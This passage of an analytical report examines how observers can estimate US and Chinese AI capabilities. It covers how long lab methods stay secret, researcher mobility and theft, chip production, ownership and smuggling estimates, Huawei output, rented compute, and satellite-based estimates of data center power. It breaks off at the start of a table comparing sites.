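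How long companies withhold their methods is harder to measure. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Among major methods, the best-documented example is probably the one behind reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff believed they had made a breakthrough of this kind. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published a working method with R1 in January 2025, 14 months after the Reuters report and four months after o1.

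DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, before o1 came out, so R1 does not show that OpenAI's secret took four months to leak. DeepSeek may have learned little more from OpenAI than that the approach worked, which anyone could see once o1 was on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice, and contrast them with subtle training tricks that leave no visible trace. Those tricks could stay private for much longer, and outsiders would not know there was anything to look for.

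### Knowledge that moves with people

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic almost immediately. Trade secret law forbids her to take documents, but she will remember which experiments failed. Other places are stricter. Google DeepMind has held some staff in London to non-competes of up to a year, according to Business Insider, and Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

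The investment firm SignalFire, which follows careers through online profiles, found in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic. These rates give a rough idea of how long a secret can last. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a breakthrough. If 30 people know them and a third leave within two years at a steady rate, as at OpenAI, each has about a 1.7 percent chance of leaving in any month, and the first will leave after about two months on average. At Anthropic's rate, the first will leave after less than four months on average.

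Most people who leave don't take a method straight to a competitor. If one in ten does, then at OpenAI's rate of departures it would take 20 months on average for a method to reach a competitor this way. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but a wait of that length would explain why companies are better at keeping a secret for a few months than for several years.

Far fewer researchers move between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025, a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. If ten of the 30 people who know a secret were of Chinese origin and left at that rate, the first would leave after about four years. The sample is small and includes academics, and departures may have sped up since Chinese companies began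 to match American salaries.

Some recent moves have involved very senior people. Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to run its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist by the end of that year. The number of such moves is a poor measure of how much knowledge went with them, because one person who knows why a large training run failed may be more useful to a rival than 50 who don't.

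MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, made the best-known count of where AI researchers come from. It looked at researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and treated them as the top fifth of the field. Of these, 47 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China, up from 11 percent three years earlier. Among the top 2 percent, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China.

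Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the 211 people named on five DeepSeek papers and could trace the careers of 201. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American institution. This weakens the idea that DeepSeek owes its methods mainly to people who brought them home from abroad, though 49 people are more than enough to have brought some back.

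Both counts depend on published author lists. DeepSeek's are unusually revealing because its R1 paper put an asterisk next to the names of contributors who had since left. Companies that stop publishing disappear from this data, so an analyst who relies on it will overlook the people working on the most secret projects.

China has made it harder for its AI researchers to go abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterward if they went anyway. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Such limits reduce what foreigners and Chinese researchers learn from each other in informal conversations at conferences. Foreign governments can also infer from the limits which people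 China considers valuable.

### Theft

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an outsider might obtain them. They consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, who rated human sources and careless staff as a serious threat even when the adversary had few resources. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained briefly. Participants thought an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

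The experts gave yes-or-no judgments of what was feasible, so their answers don't show how often such theft occurs. Court records confirm at least one case, that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems in May 2022. He pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 to a personal account over the following year, while he was in contact with Chinese technology companies. Google found out in December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Court records may miss spies who are more careful or who only memorize information.

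In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that they could expect to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Two years later, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind in the tests described in the previous section. Leaks could explain this, but Chinese developers could equally have found the methods themselves, read them in papers or made up the difference through distillation.

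A company can slow the losses by telling each employee only what their job requires. Aschenbrenner points to trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The RAND report sets out five levels of protection and finds the first two close to ordinary good practice. The top two would involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations, and companies might need the state's help to reach them. These measures would slow research, so a company racing its rivals will be reluctant to adopt them.

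### The DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering questions from investors in the company's first round of outside institutional funding, and someone leaked a transcript. Liang discussed Huawei's chips, DeepSeek's own computing and the prospects for Chinese hardware. He said DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he treated as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation.

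Cunningham tested the ratio against the chips' published specifications and a model of their performance. He found that one Nvidia chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips when answering users' questions, where moving data in and out of memory is usually the bottleneck, so four to one is a fair planning figure. For training a frontier model, which needs far more calculation and constant communication between chips, the ratio is eight or ten to one. At that ratio, the 16,000 chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

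Cunningham then checked whether a stock of that size fitted DeepSeek's usage. He used the company's estimated revenue and its prices to put its paid traffic at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips could realistically handle 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4 Flash model, or 3 to 5 trillion if all of it went to V4 Pro. The claim is therefore plausible, but he could not confirm the number of chips or tell whether DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for V4's initial training, the most demanding stage. Huawei's announcement was vague about this, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still keeps its Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

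A founder raising money has reason to make his chip supply sound secure. But Liang was speaking in private, and Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated him and that he put the next funding round on hold. A staged leak is therefore unlikely, and the transcript is better evidence than a press release. The transcript also covered the 16,000 chips, which outsiders would have had trouble finding. Cunningham estimates that they would draw about 23 megawatts, little enough to go unnoticed among ordinary data centers.

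### Secrecy under wartime control

The Manhattan Project had far stronger protection than any AI company has, with military police, censored mail and work divided so that most employees did not know the project's purpose. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that fewer than one employee in a thousand was a Soviet spy, but that the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, did so in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested the bomb.

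Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years to explode a copy of the American bomb, in August 1949, because it still had to produce the plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimates that it would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so by his estimate the theft saved two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, since Soviet scientists checked everything for fear of planted errors, though he allows that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty." An AI developer could check a stolen training method in days with a small experiment. It would still need the chips to use the method at full scale, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

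As a way to observe a rival, Soviet spying mattered more for the uncertainty it removed than for the time it saved. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, told his Soviet contact that Moscow ought to "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction," and it did. The United States had no comparable sources in the Soviet program. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before analysts had finished examining the fallout, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

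Secrecy worked better against Germany. In 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found it suitable for a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish. German physicists made their own measurement with impure graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They had no spy to tell them of Fermi's result, and its secrecy helped keep them on heavy water for the rest of the war.

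The atomic spies helped the Soviet Union mostly out of conviction, and no state today has that kind of following among scientists. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money and nationalism will matter more as motives in AI, because private companies do the work and the penalties are lower. Stolen ideas will matter more if progress comes from a few insights that can be stated briefly than if it comes mainly from larger training runs.

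### What a missing paper reveals

Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals to see how others had received his work on uranium. He found almost nothing on nuclear fission. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

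Flyorov could notice the gap because the same physicists had published freely until 1940. In AI, the clearest gaps appeared in 2023, when OpenAI stopped describing its models, and in 2025, when Google DeepMind began to delay its papers. From each gap, rivals could tell roughly when the company decided its methods were worth hiding, but not what the methods were. The leading American companies now all withhold their main methods, so rivals can no longer tell from a company's silence whether it has made a breakthrough.

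Chinese developers still publish enough for a change to stand out. If DeepSeek released a strong model without its usual report, foreign analysts would have good reason to suspect a new method, or new hardware that the company did not want to name. They would need another source to tell which it was, or whether the government had ordered DeepSeek to stop publishing.

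## Counting the chips

A developer that learns a rival's methods still needs chips to use them at full scale. Only a few companies make and sell these chips, and most of them report their revenue to investors, so outsiders can estimate how many chips exist and who bought them. These estimates are good for the world total and the large American buyers, but much rougher for China, which buys some chips legally, smuggles others, makes its own and rents more abroad.

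### A short list of makers

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production.

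TSMC's packaging output is a better guide to the number of AI chips than its output of logic dies, because nearly all of this kind of packaging goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of both the world's capacity for such packaging and its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Phones and ordinary processors take much of the remaining logic production.

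### From company accounts to chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue from computing hardware each quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It estimates about $126 billion in revenue for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Reported prices ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, so the price is the least certain number in the calculation.

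In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped about 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers, 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15 percent too low. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total was about 7 percent too low.

Estimates for companies that disclose less can be much worse. Amazon designs its own chip, Trainium2, mostly for Anthropic's use. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, extrapolating from two large data centers, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had come closer a year earlier by using TSMC's packaging plans to forecast 1.1 million for 2025 alone.

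Company accounts show who paid for chips, but the chips may have gone elsewhere. In its fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 percent of its revenue but shipped less than 2 percent there. Customs records show where goods crossed a border, but they usually group AI servers with other computers and depend on what the shipper declares. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may be somewhere else.

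### Chips without a known owner

The same subtraction works for the whole world:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips traced to owners

To work out who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For CoreWeave, the largest specialist cloud company, it uses filings that give the company's power capacity. Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 implied revenue of $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

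Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for the subtraction from Epoch AI. They count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced as traced to an owning company, which leaves 4.5 million. Of those, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

They describe these totals as numbers of chips, but the unit must be H100-equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI gives about 20 million H100e as the total sold by the makers it tracks. The Chinese share also fits, since 1.12 million is 5.5 percent of 20.2 million, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent. The number of physical chips depends heavily on the type of chip. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's older 910B as about a third of one, so 4.5 million H100e could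 be 1.8 million Blackwells or more than 13 million 910Bs.

The Chinese chips have known buyers as a group, which leaves 3.36 million H100e, or 17 percent of the total, without an identified owner. Most of that probably belongs to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI lists dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further tracing would leave roughly a million H100e with no known owner, but nobody has done the tracing.

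Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the traced total is 5 percent too high, the real remainder is 5.3 million instead of 4.5 million, and the part with no identified owner grows by nearly a quarter. The production figure also leaves out smaller families of chips, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own designs. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock, but even 5 percent would be another million H100e.

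This account stops at the end of 2025 and will quickly go out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e during 2026, more than all the makers it tracks had sold in total by the end of 2025.

The count also shows who owns the chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their computing appears under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, but does not disclose how it divides them among its AI laboratory, search and advertising businesses, and cloud customers. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn a good deal about Google's total computing but much less about the share its AI researchers get.

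### Estimating the smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025. Chips smuggled into China are probably counted in the 3.36 million, because smugglers seem to get them mostly through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The 1.12 million does not include them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips with two models. One adds up chips that left the legal supply chain, and the other adds up chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

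The diversion model starts with 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists made public, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They range from a college student with six chips to Supermicro, an American server maker. U.S. prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. Prosecutors specify that only $510 million of the Supermicro servers reached China, though they imply that most of the rest did too. The model therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000. It subtracts about another 20 percent for false or exaggerated reports.

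To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent of smuggled chips have been detected, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It bases this partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a smuggler once can often trace earlier shipments. The estimate is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

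A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total is 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 for the accuracy of the reports gives 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 0.25 gives 612,000. The full model's median is about 530,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

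| Assumption | Range | Lowest estimate (H100e) | Highest estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 10% to 80% | 191,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Share of Supermicro and Megaspeed chips that arrived | half to all, none to all | 322,000 | 902,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 467,000 | 719,000 |

Varying the detection rate alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight, which nearly reproduces the full model's 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

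The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops offering banned chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the total for the year would be about 144,000.

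For 2025, it widens the range to 20–200 sellers. It also raises the ceiling on sales for April to July, when the United States had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months. For both years combined, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

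A weighted average of the two models, with more weight on diversion, has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure despite the weights, because an average of two numbers is high whenever either of them is very high. The interval's lower end is above that of both models, since both would have to be low at once to bring the average down. This holds only if the errors in the two models are unrelated. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty at the low end is likely somewhat greater.

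Two other groups have published estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate of its own for 2025. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100e:

| Estimate (H100e, 90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
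|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Part of the difference comes from assumptions about the mix of chips. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips in 2024 were A100s, an older and weaker model, whereas ChinaTalk counted them all as H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does. The rough agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based its model of resale on the CNAS method. New cases can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

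If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling raises Chinese companies' total from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million H100e, or from 5.5 to 9 percent of the world's total. At the upper end of the interval, most of China's computing power would come from smuggled chips, but Chinese companies would still own about 2.7 million H100e, little more than half of what Google has.

### What Huawei makes

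The concentration that helps analysts count Nvidia's chips is less useful for counting Chinese ones. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, has no public shareholders and does not publish production figures for its Ascend chips. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000, the investment firm Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The department's figure may be lower because it counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei was also using dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimated about 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure falls well below that range.

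Memory gives a partly independent check. Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. That would be enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and much of it went into the 2025 production. For 2026, Epoch AI adds up what each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips with ordinary memory, which Chinese suppliers can make in quantity
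- 430,000 from what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory

The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. The figures match partly by construction, because half of the total comes from a press report of Huawei's own plan for one model, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory doesn't limit production of chips that don't use it. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. After that, an analyst could estimate Huawei's production of more capable chips largely from the output of one Chinese memory maker, CXMT, though smuggled memory would still be hard to detect.

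The 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. Even if Huawei made twice as many, the comparison between the two countries would barely change, though an error of that size would matter far more to an estimate of China's own total. The H100e figure overstates what the chips deliver, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

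Other Chinese makers' chips can be easier to count. Cambricon, which trades on the Shanghai stock exchange, disclosed that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI used revenue from Cambricon's small embedded chips to estimate that they made up about 7,000 of the total, leaving about 110,000 data center chips.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data center outside China, which American rules have generally allowed as long as the customer and purpose aren't prohibited. ChinaTalk puts the total at about a million H100e, more than any other source of Chinese computing power:

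| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The biggest unknown in the rental figure is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added ranges for other known projects in Southeast Asia, the United States and Europe, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Like the detection rate in the smuggling models, the multiplier accounts for activity that observers have missed, but it has even less evidence behind it. All four large American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves Chinese companies.

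ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backward from how much computing China's AI models need for training and for answering users. He arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e as well, and the two researchers compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide, and ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if its number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

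The global total already counts rented chips under their owners, such as Oracle, so they must be subtracted there when they are added to China's total. On this basis, China has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in chips that its companies bought legally or made. Including smuggled chips raises the share to 9 percent, and including rented chips as well raises it to 14 percent. The 14 percent figure best describes what Chinese companies can use now, but they could lose the rented chips within weeks if the United States banned the rentals.

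It is less clear how much rented chips help with training. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented on the article that distance hardly matters for training and that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about distance, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data within one site.

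### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for the country's computing power. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official speech that put China's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second, so the total looks enormous beside estimates of one or two million chips. Totals like this have contributed to claims that China has a vast undisclosed stock of chips.

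The number of H100s the official total represents depends on the precision of the calculations, because chips calculate much faster with shorter numbers. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers and 0.067 with 32-bit numbers. The total is equivalent to 0.8 million H100s if it refers to 8-bit calculations, 1.6 million if 16-bit and about 24 million if 32-bit. The 32-bit reading would give China more AI computing power than Epoch AI counts in the world.

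Chinese officials have generally stated their recent totals for AI computing at 16-bit precision. On that reading, the 1.6 million is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside China, and the official total gives no reason to suspect a large hidden stock. The comparison is rough, because the government could be counting older chips that the outside estimates omit, or missing smuggled chips that their owners don't declare.

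### Trackers and location checks

Investigators could narrow these ranges if they could follow individual chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted to China. Some devices were on the boxes, and others were hidden in the packaging or inside the servers. Smugglers know about the devices, and in court papers from a case that month, one participant tells another to look carefully for a tracker. The devices help build cases against particular sellers, but they do not measure the whole flow because investigators track suspicious shipments rather than a random sample.

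A location check would cover every chip that supports it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometers away. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore at its nearest point. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection also causes delay.

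In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location verification on export-controlled chips. Nvidia later developed software that customers could install to report where their chips are. A voluntary system would mostly cover honest buyers, although a seller that refused to install it would attract attention. It would also do little to measure rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is and only the customer's identity is uncertain. To track rentals, ChinaTalk wants a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report the Chinese ones.

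Proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, of which seven include a registry of where chips are, six include tracking of production, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade. In the arrangement they describe, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and halt production at any plant they could not track. They consider this technically feasible and leave aside the legal and commercial objections. A registry of new chips would not locate the ones already sold, including any in hidden clusters, but those would soon make up a minority of the world's computing power. If the registry had started in January 2026, Nvidia's expected output for that year alone would have brought its coverage to more than half.

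China would have to accept such tracking for its own chips, and it already objects to tracking in American ones. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors." Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20. This left them more dependent on Huawei's chips, whose numbers are harder for foreigners to estimate.

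## Seeing data centers from orbit and estimating their power

Sales records can show how many chips a country has bought, but not where the chips are or whether they are switched on. Satellites can supply some of that information by photographing the cooling equipment outside large data centers. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much power the chips inside can draw, then converts the result into H100-equivalents. It publishes its formulas, so outsiders can check each step.

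### Finding a site

Analysts usually have a lead before they search a map. Epoch AI first hears of most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. It learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, for example. Knowing that some were in Madison County, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and found large buildings on it, which they matched to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one.

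Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof, backup diesel generators sit in rows beside it, and a substation connects it to the power grid. American substations are easy to recognize because they are outdoors, but Chinese ones are often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, and recommends using images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less.

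### From fans to megawatts

The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate this capacity to things a photograph shows, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. Counting the fans takes images of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. Two formulas then give the power:

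IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

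The model can be checked against a permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry convention is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's figure.

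Epoch AI could compare its model with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Compared with other reference values, such as estimates based on the number of chips, its results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. These comparisons make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the reference data after initially finding larger errors. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. A fairer guide is Epoch AI's own summary that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

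Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because a building that size could not plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed a less extreme error. Some sites have no visible cooling equipment to measure. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

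Air quality permits provide a second way to estimate a data center's power. American developers need them for diesel backup generators, and the permits often list the number and size of the generators. Total backup capacity used to be a good approximation of peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some based on reported power and others on cooling or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

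### From megawatts to computing power

The last step depends on which chips the data center uses. The version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip used at Abilene draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. For that system, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to include the rest of the server, networking and other computing equipment, for a total of 2.09 kilowatts per chip. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so one H100-equivalent (H100e) needs about 0.84 kilowatts.

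Each building at Abilene has 147 megawatts of total power. Dividing by a PUE of 1.4 leaves 105 megawatts for computing, enough for about 50,000 Blackwells, or 126,000 H100e. The site's eight buildings would have 840 megawatts of IT power and hold about a million H100e. Epoch AI listed 824 megawatts and 1.019 million H100e in late November 2026. This agreement supports the arithmetic but doesn't independently test the inputs, because Epoch AI's figures rest on much the same factors.

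Companies usually don't say which chips a data center uses, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. The method therefore depends partly on the chip counts in the previous section. Some of those counts, such as xAI's, come from Epoch AI's own study of the company's data centers. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only ownership figures that don't depend on its data center estimates.

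The factor for converting power into computing capacity also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, the leading sites' computing capacity per watt doubles in a little under two years. An analyst who used a year-old factor for the newest site would underestimate its capacity by about 30 percent.

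### Horinger and Colossus 2

The choice of chip matters most in comparisons between the United States and China. Huawei owns a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, and has the most computing capacity of any known site. A second Chinese site, in Ulanqab, comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Dividing power by computing capacity shows how much the ratio varies:

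| Site | Likely chips | IT power | Computing capacity | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
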